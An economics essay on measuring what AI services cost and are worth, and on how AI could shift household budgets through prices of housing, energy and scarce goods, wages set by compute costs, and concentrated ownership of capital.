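Households want their tax returns finished and don't care how many tokens that takes. Newer models often use more tokens because they work through a problem at length before answering. If the price per token halves but each job takes three times as many tokens, the job costs 50% more.

Gundlach and colleagues avoid part of this problem by collecting the price of running an entire benchmark, which reflects how many tokens the model needed. They find that the price of reaching a given score fell sharply, while the cost of running the newest, most capable models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year because those models are bigger and do more reasoning. A household satisfied with last year's standard of work could save a lot, but one that needs the best available adviser, perhaps because the other side in a dispute has it too, might spend more each year.

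Zhu tries to build a quality-adjusted index of the price per completed task and concludes that the data don't show whether that price rose or fell. The central estimate ranges from a substantial fall to a substantial rise depending on the method, and every interval includes zero change. The main problem is that the token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu has to apply them to earlier months as well. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

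That uncertainty doesn't refute Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of completing tasks by the cheapest available route falls 13-fold a year. Zhu's task data can't test that estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data. For now, the claim that a given quality of AI work has become cheaper is well supported. It is much less clear how much cheaper an ordinary completed job has become, and these studies don't cover consumer subscriptions or the time people spend checking the result.

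### Nordhaus on the price of light

Economists faced the same problem with lighting. William Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) estimates the price of light itself, measured in lumen-hours, rather than the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity. A thousand lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. A conventional price index would track the prices of lighting fuels and link in each new one as it arrived. That index would have risen three- to fivefold over the same period, overstating the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

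The error was so large because each new technology gave far more light for the money than the old one, and the conventional method treated each switch as no change in price. A matched-model index has the same weakness when a new AI model replaces an old one.

Light is easier to measure than AI work, however, because two lumen-hours are twice as much light as one. There is no comparable unit for the quality of legal advice or even computer code. Zhu's capability scale ranks models fairly reliably, but the index also depends on the distances between them. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that models might have seen the test questions during training. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But the estimated annual fall in prices shrank from 40% to 29% under the paper's main method, and from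 59% to 32% under one of the alternatives.

Higher quality also doesn't always mean greater welfare. If a model's score on a mathematics test doubles, a family that uses it to plan meals may gain nothing. Nordhaus could reasonably assume that people bought lamps to get light, but people buy AI services for so many purposes that no single scale of capability fits them all.

### New goods and the reservation price

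Some AI services will be new to the people who buy them. A household that could never afford a private tutor may now use an AI tutor, which has no earlier price to compare with its current one. A price index that adds the AI tutor to its basket once it is on sale will include later changes in its price, but not the benefit of the tutor becoming available.

The standard solution uses a reservation price, the lowest price at which the household would buy none of the good. We treat the tutor as if it had always been for sale at that price, so its arrival becomes an ordinary price cut from the reservation price to the actual price.

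Suppose the household uses an AI tutor for 100 hours a year at $4 an hour, and would stop using it altogether at $40. If its demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the gain is the triangle between the demand curve and the price:

gain = ½ × (40 − 4) × 100 = $1,800 a year

The formula includes one-half because the household values the first hour of tutoring at nearly $40 and the last at $4.

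We rarely observe anyone buying at close to the reservation price. If demand drops quickly above $4, and the household would buy only a few badly needed hours at prices near $30, the gain is much smaller than $1,800, even with the same reservation price. If spending shares are constant, the household would buy a little tutoring at any price, so there is no finite reservation price. Estimates for new goods are therefore particularly sensitive to the formula, as the household's equivalent income was.

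### Services that cost nothing

Many AI services are also free, so even a perfect index of what people pay would leave out their value. Economists measure this value as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they pay. GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is a proposal to estimate this surplus and report it alongside GDP. Brynjolfsson (2025) describes its theory as extending the reservation-price method to goods with no price, which gives a lower bound on how much a new good adds to real growth.

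The data come from asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. Consumer surplus measures changes in well-being more directly than GDP does, but it had been hard to estimate, so Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis developed this approach for digital goods in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018). In the versions that economists call incentive compatible, participants may have to follow through on their answers, so someone who says they would give up a service for $20 may receive the $20 and lose the service.

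Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up access to all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. From the answers, the researchers fitted a curve showing what share of users would refuse each amount. The average value is the area under that curve up to $500:

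average value = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ (share who would refuse p dollars) dp

They then multiplied the average by 12 months and by an estimate of the number of adult users.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

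In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates the total value for July 2026 at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users. Collis earlier calculated a total of $97 billion for 2024.

These sums are far larger than estimated worldwide consumer revenue, which was $14.2 billion in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude from this comparison that users receive most of the benefit. This is a good reason to doubt that spending on AI is a fair guide to its value, though the totals are much less certain.

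A minority of users account for most of the surplus. If every user valued access at the median of $11.48, the March 2026 total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. In the data behind the 2024 estimate, 44% of users would have given up the tools for a month for $1, while 12% of the March 2026 sample refused $500. The researchers cap each value at $500, so the true average could be higher, but they have little information about the users who affect it most.

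The answers also may not match what people would actually do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this hypothetical bias as a limitation and leave a test against real choices for later work. They also point out that giving up AI for a year might require more than 12 times the compensation for a month. Someone without a chatbot for a month may be able to put off a difficult task until the month ends, but might lose their job if they had to go a year without one.

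The value of access also depends on who else has it. A student who gives up AI for a month while everyone else keeps it may fall behind, and would want compensation for that. If the whole class gave it up, each student might ask for much less. So multiplying individual answers by the number of users may not give the total loss if everyone lost access.

At $124.50 a month, the consumer surplus from access is about $1,500 a year for the average user, or $3,000 for two users in the example household. Adding this to the $70,800 or $33,200 would count the surplus from the example's AI services twice, because equivalent income already includes it. We could add surplus only for free services outside the household's budget. The household couldn't pay rent with the $3,000 in any case. As its income fell, it might well accept less money to give up the same tools, so the stated value of free AI services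 could drop simply because users had become poorer.

### What statistical offices do about AI services

Official statistics already face most of these problems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave computer software and accessories a weight of 0.027% in the US consumer price index in December 2024. If prices in that category fell by 90%, the whole index would fall by only about 0.02%. AI may also reduce the prices of services in other categories, such as legal advice and tuition.

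The same category makes up 1.2% of the core PCE index, which excludes food and energy. The weights differ so much because BLS asks households what they spend, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the PCE index, starts from what businesses report selling. BEA had still been using the CPI's price data for the category.

Software prices in the PCE index fell by about 5% a year for 25 years, then rose by about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, an annualised rate of 73%. A reader of the index could easily conclude that computing had become worse value, even though AI models improved rapidly over the same period.

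Barbarino and colleagues identify several causes of the measured rise. The CPI category includes flash drives, whose average price on shopping sites rose by about 70% as data centres competed for memory chips. BEA's category excludes flash drives, so part of its measured rise came from products outside the category. BLS also makes no explicit adjustment for software quality and relies instead on the matched-model method. That method worked tolerably when a new edition of a program came out every few years and shops discounted the old one, but a subscription that the developer updates continually has no old edition to discount.

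Subscriptions can also make it hard to separate price from quantity. If customers use an AI feature more, the developer has to pay for more computing and may raise the monthly fee. The index then shows a higher price for the same product, although subscribers are getting more AI work.

Barbarino and colleagues try some corrections. Removing the flash drives reduces the annualised rise from 73% to 52%. To adjust for quality, they compare successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on a range of benchmarks and find an average improvement of 39.4% over the four months. If a quarter of that improvement reached consumer software, the rise would drop to 22%. If half did, it would drop to 1.1%. These figures illustrate how large the error could be. Barbarino and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark gains probably overstate gains in consumer software, and they have no direct evidence for either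 fraction.

BEA (2026) announced that from 30 September it would replace the CPI series for consumer software with a combination of that series, a producer price index for game publishing, and another for hosting and related computing services. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the aim is to better match the products in the category. The change addresses the flash-drive problem but not the lack of a quality adjustment. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) describes the changes as technically defensible but awkwardly timed, because inflation has exceeded the Federal Reserve's target for years and the independence of the statistical agencies is under attack. This awkwardness is likely to recur, since any serious quality adjustment for AI would lower measured inflation and depend on choices that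 outsiders could dispute.

Hoenig (2026) reports in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* that the CPI for software and accessories rose by a record 17% in the year to June 2026.

Other countries are still deciding which digital services to put in the basket. South Korea's statistics ministry proposed in July 2026 to add cloud storage and software subscriptions, according to MLex's *Cloud, software services to replace peanuts in proposed South Korea CPI basket* (2026). In Ukraine, a statistics official told dev.ua that he did not expect the next update to include ChatGPT subscriptions, though it might include a combined item for services such as Google One and Netflix. Adding a subscription to the basket captures later changes in its fee, but not the gain from first having the service or from improvements made while the fee stays the same.

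In its September update, BEA also changes how it measures investment advice, a service that AI might supply. BEA will estimate the quantity of portfolio management from employment data for the industry. This is reasonable while the number of clients per adviser is fairly stable. But if firms used AI to serve the same clients equally well with half the staff, and kept their fees the same, the method would show half as much advice at twice the price.

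## Pricing the goods that AI cannot make plentiful

The example household initially spends $30,000 a year on services that AI can supply, and after prices change, the same services cost $3,000. If they then became free, the household would save only another $3,000, while a further 10% rise in housing and energy prices would add $3,600 to the cost of its original purchases. Once AI services are cheap, what a household can afford depends mostly on the prices of things that are still scarce.

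Spending also tends to move towards goods that AI cannot make plentiful. If the household kept buying its old basket at the new prices, housing and energy would rise from 30% to 80% of its spending, and AI services would fall from 50% to 7%. Most households would switch towards whatever had become cheaper, which weakens this shift and can cancel it. When the price of a service falls to a tenth, people spend less on it unless they buy at least ten times as much. They might want that much more tutoring, but few would want that many more tax returns.

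### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the American economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why theatres and orchestras were so often short of money. Performing a string quartet takes four players about as long as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers now produce far more per hour and earn far more. Orchestras have to raise pay too, or lose musicians to better-paid jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and use it to explain why nursing, teaching and haircuts have become relatively expensive.

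Suppose an hour of work can produce either one shirt or one concert seat, so the two cost the same. If better machines let a worker make ten shirts an hour, a seat then costs as much as ten shirts, although the concert hasn't changed. The worker can still afford the seat because it still costs an hour's pay, while a shirt now costs only six minutes' pay.

The mechanism depends on the musician being able to take a factory job. Under full automation, a factory would have no reason to hire her, and her pay would depend on how much audiences wanted a human performer. In the example economy, wages and the price of human services both fall by half, while the price of AI services falls by 90%. Human services therefore become five times as expensive relative to AI services. So relative prices can move as Baumol described while the people providing the services earn less.

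### What stays scarce

Land in a particular place is the clearest example of a fixed-supply good, one whose quantity barely rises when people pay more for it. The supply of energy and most materials is more flexible, because high prices encourage companies to build power stations and open mines, though this can take years. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, and restricted road lanes or flight paths for people in a hurry as other examples of fixed-supply goods. Patents and trade secrets can also keep a product scarce when machines could copy it for almost nothing.

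Some goods are scarce for social reasons. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how much others have of it. A degree from a selective university helps its holder get a job partly because most other applicants don't have one. Hirsch compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Purchasing power can therefore overstate gains in welfare. If every family buys a car twice as impressive as its last, a price index that adjusts for quality counts a large gain, even though no family has moved ahead of its neighbours.

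Contests such as litigation, marketing and cybersecurity work similarly. Trammell considers a case where buyers care about their share of total use, c/C, where c is the buyer's own use and C is everyone's combined. If everyone's use doubles, an extra unit is worth about half as much to each buyer, its price halves, and total spending stays the same. A tenant and a landlord who can each afford ten times as much AI legal work may therefore get the same verdict as before.

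Total spending on contests such as lawsuits and wars could also fall or rise. Once both sides in a lawsuit have prepared thoroughly, the evidence may decide the outcome, so further legal work is worth little. In a war, Trammell suggests, the side that spends more might win almost automatically, and military spending could then take a growing share of the economy.

The last kind of good that may stay scarce is the human-intrinsic good, which people value partly because a human provides it. Live music and sport are the usual examples, and some people would want a human nurse or priest. Incomes depend heavily on which kind of scarce good people spend their money on, because nearly everyone has some time to sell but many people own no land.

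### How a mild taste for human work could dominate spending

Trammell gives a simple model in which machines can provide a good life by themselves, yet people end up spending nearly all their money on human work. Each person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and services they consume, L is the amount of human work they consume, and e is about 2.718. The taste for human work is mild. However much of it people consume, it adds less than one point of satisfaction, while machine goods can add almost ten.

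In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit gives. This is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for human work. Multiplying each by the quantity consumed gives the share of spending that goes to human work:

share = Le^−L ÷ (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

Machines can build more machines, so K can grow without limit, but each person can do only a limited amount of work. The table therefore keeps L at one unit.

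| Machine goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human work | Share of satisfaction from human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 7% |
| 5 | 52% | 6% |
| 10 | 99% | 6% |

Once K is above 1, the price of machine goods falls faster than their quantity rises, so people spend a shrinking share of their income on them. A unit of human work costs a tenth of a unit of machine goods when K is 1, and about 810 units when K is 10. Labour's share of national income moves towards one.

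The last column matters more for welfare. When K is 10, people spend 1% of their money on machine goods but get 94% of their satisfaction from them. Spending is a poor guide to what makes people's lives go well because it reflects the value of one more unit, not the value of the whole amount.

Human work is also a luxury in this model. Trammell considers an economy with five units of machine goods and one unit of human work per person. Someone with less than about 38% of the average income would buy no human work, while a very rich person would spend around five-sixths of their income on it. If care followed this pattern, the rich would have human carers and everyone else would be looked after by machines.

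Standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility because they combine everything the economy produces into a single quantity called output. People can consume a unit of output or turn it into a unit of machinery, so the relative price of machines and consumer goods never changes. In these models, the labour share falls towards zero if machines can do everything needed to produce output. Trammell separates machines from consumer goods, so that machines can multiply without human help while consumers still want some human work.

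### Why spending might go elsewhere

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run. One reason is that human work would compete for spending with all the other scarce goods. In the United States, mining alone accounts for 1.2% of GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1%, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%. Both sectors are a small part of the economy, and it isn't obvious that spending would move to musicians rather than to the owners of minerals or beaches.

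People may also tire of extra machine goods more slowly than the model assumes. Its result depends on the value of an extra machine good falling by more than half each time the quantity doubles. That seems likely for cars and clothes, but it may not hold for a longer life. Trammell also imagines a philanthropist who values each additional happy artificial mind as much as the last. If this person kept accumulating machines to create them, their spending alone could in principle push the labour share towards zero. Such tastes are unusual, but if wealth were concentrated enough, the preferences of a few very rich people could greatly affect the labour share.

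Time is the more ordinary constraint. A concert costs its audience an evening as well as the price of a ticket. Trammell changes the model to show how this could eliminate demand for human work:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent with a human-provided good, and N is the quality of what machines provide the rest of the time. Spending any time on the human good makes the person worse off whenever N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1. If N is 2, this happens once K passes about 0.7, and the person would then turn down the human good even if it were free. Trammell's example is rich passengers who prefer a driverless Waymo and wouldn't take even a free Uber with a human driver.

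The argument depends on the assumption that machine entertainment keeps improving and human entertainment doesn't. Trammell acknowledges that better sound equipment has made concerts more enjoyable, but he expects advanced technology to improve machine-made experiences by at least as much. This is plausible for taxi rides but much less obvious for care, because some people would find an hour with a machine carer lonely, however capable it was.

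He argues from history that new products keep absorbing the money that people would otherwise spend on an old favourite. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to less than 20% today, although its maker could produce as much or as little as it liked. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend everything on songs, but people went on to invent new goods such as cars and smartphones.

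These examples are good evidence that one old product rarely takes over an economy, but weaker evidence about human work, because most of the products that replaced horses and cheese still needed a lot of it. Trammell also cites Joachim Hubmer's research, which finds that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take more labour to produce. The labour share still fell as the country got richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. Hubmer's measure also counts all the labour in a supply chain, including work that customers never see and probably wouldn't miss.

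Competition for status could also favour either labour or capital. Rich people might hire human staff because such staff are scarce. They might equally compete by owning sports teams and rocket companies, or by having the largest fortune, which would encourage them to accumulate capital.

The evidence is inconclusive on how much human work people would buy once they no longer needed it. A low labour share wouldn't necessarily mean low wages. Trammell compares human workers to Italians, who earn a small part of the world's income but more than they would if they had nobody else to trade with. A high labour share could come from the earnings of a few famous performers and do little to help the example household.

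### How machines could outbid people for land

AI production might also make scarce goods harder for people to afford by using them itself. A simple model shows how. Suppose output Y depends on a fixed amount of land T and an amount of work N, which people and machines can supply equally well:

Y = A × T^α × N^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to landowners. In a competitive market, the wage w is what one more unit of work adds to output, and the rent r is what one more unit of land adds:

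w = (1 − α)Y/N and r = αY/T

Dividing the first by the second gives the amount of land that a unit of work can rent:

w/r = ((1 − α)/α) × (T/N)

If machines increase the total amount of work tenfold, a person's hourly wage rents a tenth as much land. Better technology doesn't change this, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. It does increase how much the wage buys of other goods. If α is 0.2, a tenfold increase in work with no change in technology lowers the wage by 37% in terms of output, and a 58% improvement in technology would restore it.

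When the supply of an input such as land is fixed, human and machine workers compete for it and its owners collect the gain. If machines could reproduce everything that production needs, more machine workers would come with more equipment for everyone to use, and wages would not have to fall in the long run.

People also need land to live on. Even if their wages still bought as many manufactured goods, tenants could be worse off if richer people and more profitable businesses bid up rents where the tenants wanted to live. Some would move to the edge of the city and spend more time commuting. A field would stop producing food if a solar developer could pay more for it than a farmer could.

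Several things could prevent or soften this outcome. The model treats all land as alike, but data centres don't need to be near schools or relatives, and much of the land they could use is in places where few people want to live. People have also found ways to use less land, such as growing more food per acre and fitting more homes on a site with taller buildings. In the model, such changes would appear as a lower α or a larger effective T.

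When a city reserves land for housing, residents don't have to outbid a data centre for it, but rents stay high if the city also limits how many homes developers can build there. A government could tax land rents to compensate tenants, since the tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land.

### The example household's housing and energy

If the household spent everything on housing and energy, its later income of $24,000 would buy 80% less than its original $60,000 did. If its income stayed at $60,000, it would buy 50% less.

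The household loses in both cases, but with $60,000 it can still afford everything it used to buy. With $24,000, it could get only two-thirds of the housing and energy it used before, even if it spent all its money on them. Cheap AI services may not make up for this, as the earlier calculation with a necessary minimum of housing and energy showed. If most people in an economy that was rich overall were in that position, it would be what some writers call absolute disempowerment.

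Owning a home could protect the household from much of the increase. Suppose $12,000 of its original $18,000 went to housing and $6,000 to energy. If the household pays a fixed mortgage rather than rent, its housing payment stays at $12,000 when rents double.

| | Rents its home | Has a fixed mortgage | Has paid off its mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $24,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Energy | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
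| Services AI can supply | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Services from people | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| **Cost of the old basket** | **$45,000** | **$33,000** | **$21,000** |
| **Left from $24,000** | **−$21,000** | **−$9,000** | **$3,000** |

If the household has paid off its mortgage by the time its income falls, it can afford everything it used to have. The table leaves out repairs and property tax, which might rise with the value of the land. A price index based on market rents would give all three versions of the household the same real income unless the statistician also added the rent that owners save to their income.

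### Electricity and memory chips in 2025 and 2026

AI developers already compete with households for electricity. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, report that data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, and cite a projection of 9% to 17% by 2030. How much this raises prices depends on how readily other customers use less and power companies supply more. For small changes,

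rise in price (%) ≈ rise in demand (%) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where each elasticity is the percentage response to a 1% change in price. Customers respond little in the short run, with an elasticity of around 0.1. If supply responds equally little, 2% more demand raises the price by about 10%. If the supply elasticity is 1.9, the price rises by only 1%.

The clearest signs of scarcity come from PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale power market in much of the eastern United States. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, reports that average electricity use there rose 2.2% in the first seven months of 2026 from a year earlier, while the total cost of wholesale power per megawatt-hour rose 46%. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 9% of that year's wholesale price to existing and forecast data centres.

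The 9% is a share of the whole price, not of the increase. It also covers only the capacity market, where PJM pays power stations to be available in future years, and leaves out any effect on the price of the electricity itself. The monitor estimates that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the capacity charges from four auctions, Utility Dive reports. Because the auctions cover future years, customers can pay for the expected needs of data centres that don't exist yet.

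Even with payments on this scale, PJM bought less capacity than its reserve target required. The shortfall grew from about 210 megawatts in the auction for 2026/27 to about 6,520 megawatts in the next, according to Utility Dive.

The monitor's figures leave out the price of the electricity itself, which Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate nationally in *Processing Power*. They modelled which power stations would run each hour with and without data centres, and found that existing data centres had raised American wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average. By 2028, the increase could be about 20% with moderate construction, or 50% if companies build everything they propose and use it heavily. For past years, the model assumes the same power stations would have been available without data centres. It therefore measures how tight the existing system is and doesn't account for power stations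 that companies built because they expected data centres to need them.

Watten and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about household bills. They estimate that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average residential electricity price by about 6%. The retail price covers the fixed costs of power lines and power stations as well as fuel. A large new customer spreads the fixed costs over more electricity, and new power stations can cost less per unit of electricity than the average existing one.

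States with cheap electricity may attract data centres, which could produce the same pattern even if data centres didn't affect prices. To deal with this, Watten and colleagues used the length of each state's highways in a 1947 federal plan. Companies later laid fibre-optic cable along these routes, and data centres need fast connections. Once population and GDP are taken into account, a plan that old shouldn't affect today's electricity prices in any other way.

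The method is clever but not decisive. The highway plan predicts the growth of data centres fairly weakly (its F-statistic is 7.8, and researchers often look for at least 10), although a test designed for weak predictors also supports the result. States with long highways are often large and sparsely populated, and may have cheap wind power or gas for reasons unrelated to data centres, but the result held when the researchers controlled for new electricity generation by type. In a summary of the study, Watten and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to the larger AI facilities now under construction, or where shortages of turbines and transformers delay new supply.

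Other evidence on whether data centres raise retail electricity prices is mixed. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found that retail prices rose slightly on average in a group of American counties after their first data centre arrived. In Virginia, where data centres use over 20% of the electricity, prices rose at close to the national average rate up to 2024. Prices in California rose by nearly 40% over a similar period, largely because of the cost of wildfires.

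The studies conflict less than their headlines do. Data centres can raise the wholesale price while lowering the average cost of the grid, and household bills reflect both. The retail study also ends in 2024, before the large increases in PJM. Data centres were probably cheap to accommodate while the grid had spare capacity, and became expensive where their demand grew faster than supply.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of 371 announced projects in Texas that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, residential electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 for a home that used 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a summer month. Just over two-thirds of the increase came from wholesale prices and the rest from charges for strengthening the grid.

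When Zhou and colleagues allowed companies to build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. The main case assumed that companies would build new power lines along with new plants. Without new lines, the investment needed rose from $4.54 billion to $16.7 billion a year, and local shortages persisted. The simulation covers announced projects, some of which may never open.

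Memory chips are a smaller example. Barbarino and colleagues found that the price of flash drives rose by about 70% as data centres competed for memory, which suggests that AI can make an ordinary household purchase much more expensive within a few months. But flash drives are only one product, and manufacturers can make more memory chips if prices stay high long enough for them to build new factories.

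In all these cases, people still did most of the work and most households still lived on wages. Data centres raised the price of some things that households buy, but had not taken away the income households needed to pay for them. The electricity data also reflect how quickly human crews can build power stations and how readily officials approve them. In an economy run by AI, demand for energy could grow much faster, but robots might also build power stations much faster, and we cannot tell from the 2025 and 2026 data which effect would be larger.

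These studies also do not measure rents or land prices, although the example household spends twice as much on housing as on energy. Robots that built homes cheaply would reduce the part of the rent that pays for the building, but a family that wanted to stay near its relatives would still have to bid for one of a limited number of sites.

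## Finding out who receives the income

Whether a family can buy a home near its relatives depends on its own income and the incomes of the people bidding against it. The example household loses $36,000 of income while the economy produces far more than before, so other people must be receiving a larger share of the output.

People can gain a claim on AI output by working for a wage, owning something needed for production, or receiving a transfer. The household gets $6,000 from wages and the other $18,000 from dividends and transfers.

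### Wages and the cost of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work and the supply of compute kept growing. Restrepo is a Yale economist who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work increases or its price keeps rising. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. As examples, he suggests hospitality, the arts, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

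For any kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + q/α

where L is the hours people spend on it, q is the compute that firms devote to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one human hour.

Suppose people maintained all the power lines and machines did everything else. Compute would keep growing while human hours stayed the same, so maintenance would limit the growth of the rest of the economy and become more expensive. Eventually it would be profitable to use machines for maintenance too. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so machines would end up doing at least part of the work at each one, though people may still work alongside them.

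From then on, an hour of human work is worth the compute that it frees for other uses. If one more unit of compute adds A to output, the hourly wage is

w = A × α

For example, if replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes five units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce $3 worth of goods, the bookkeeper earns $15 an hour. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead. Workers earn the most in whichever job they can do that would take the most compute to replace.

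If H is the total number of human hours, Q is all the compute in the economy, and everyone has the same skill, then

output = A × (Q + αH)

labour share = αH ÷ (Q + αH)

The table sets A at 1 and assumes that all human work together is worth 100 units of compute.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

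Output grows fifty-fold and wages don't change. People who do supplementary work must also earn less than the ceiling of A × α, or firms would automate it. They might keep their jobs for good without ever getting a rise. The ceiling would not hold for human-intrinsic goods if customers refused any substitute, but Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch.

This limit seems a long way off, judging by his own figures. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all our computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million. The comparison is very rough, since a machine may need far less or far more computing than a brain to do the same job.

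### Comparative advantage and the level of wages

Economists often answer fears about wages with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose the compute needed for an hour of bookkeeping could instead design medicines worth $50. An employer would gain by paying a person anything up to $50 for the bookkeeping and using the compute for medicines. By this argument, wages could even rise as the other uses of AI become more valuable.

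Restrepo accepts that comparative advantage keeps wages above zero. But how high they are depends on the value of compute, and the $50 depends on compute being scarce. As the supply grows, firms fill the most valuable uses and move on to less valuable ones, until the compute that would replace the bookkeeper could earn only $15 elsewhere. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods itself and sets their relative price.

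That wage could still be higher than today's. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI could do all the work. If a representative group of workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing things the old way, a competitive economy would already be organised like that. Their wages outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as what they could earn inside it.

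The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and they would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise, but tenants pay land rent rather than receive it, so they could be worse off.

The result also applies to workers as a group, and some could lose badly. If inadequate algorithms hold automation back, pay for a skill drops suddenly once machines can do the last task that only workers with that skill could do. If a shortage of compute holds it back, pay changes gradually and total wages rise throughout.

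Restrepo's workers can also always sell all their hours, whereas the example household can sell only 400. Its hourly wage of $15 is worth about $41 at the old prices by the Fisher index with constant spending shares, up from $30, but only $20 by the fixed-basket index. Even if the $41 figure is right and the real hourly wage has risen, the household earns much less from work because it works so few hours.

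### Who owns the machines

If the labour share falls towards zero, what people receive depends on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages. If there are more hammers than hands to use them, an extra hammer is worth less and a worker is worth more. Once robots can use the hammers, accumulating capital no longer lowers returns in this way.

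The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth, and its Gini coefficient would rise to around 0.75. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

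But people don't hold the same mix of assets. Of the publicly traded shares held by American households, the wealthiest 1% own 54%, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shares at well over 0.9. Many of the companies that gain most from AI may also never sell shares to the public. The proportion of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

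The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their home. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation, because it contributes nothing to making computers or robots. This seems to conflict with the example, where housing doubles in price, but both could be true if homes became expensive in crowded cities and not around Kansas City. Either way, a home brings its owners no income unless they let a room or move out.

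Small differences in saving could then widen the gap. If two owners both earn 10% a year, and one reinvests 80% of it while the other reinvests 40%, their fortunes grow by 8% and 4% a year. If they started with equal fortunes, the first would be between six and seven times as rich as the second after 50 years. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

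### Objections to the ownership argument

The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds this future implausible. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, he says it would be odd for AI to become so capable and still obey human owners under the property law of 2025. He also expects that real abundance would change what people think property is. Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but lists several that Trammell and Patel's essay leaves unstated, including that humans rather than AIs go on owning most of the capital. Trammell and Patel present their essay as an account of what follows if Piketty's model comes true, so these objections limit where it applies but don't show an error in its reasoning.

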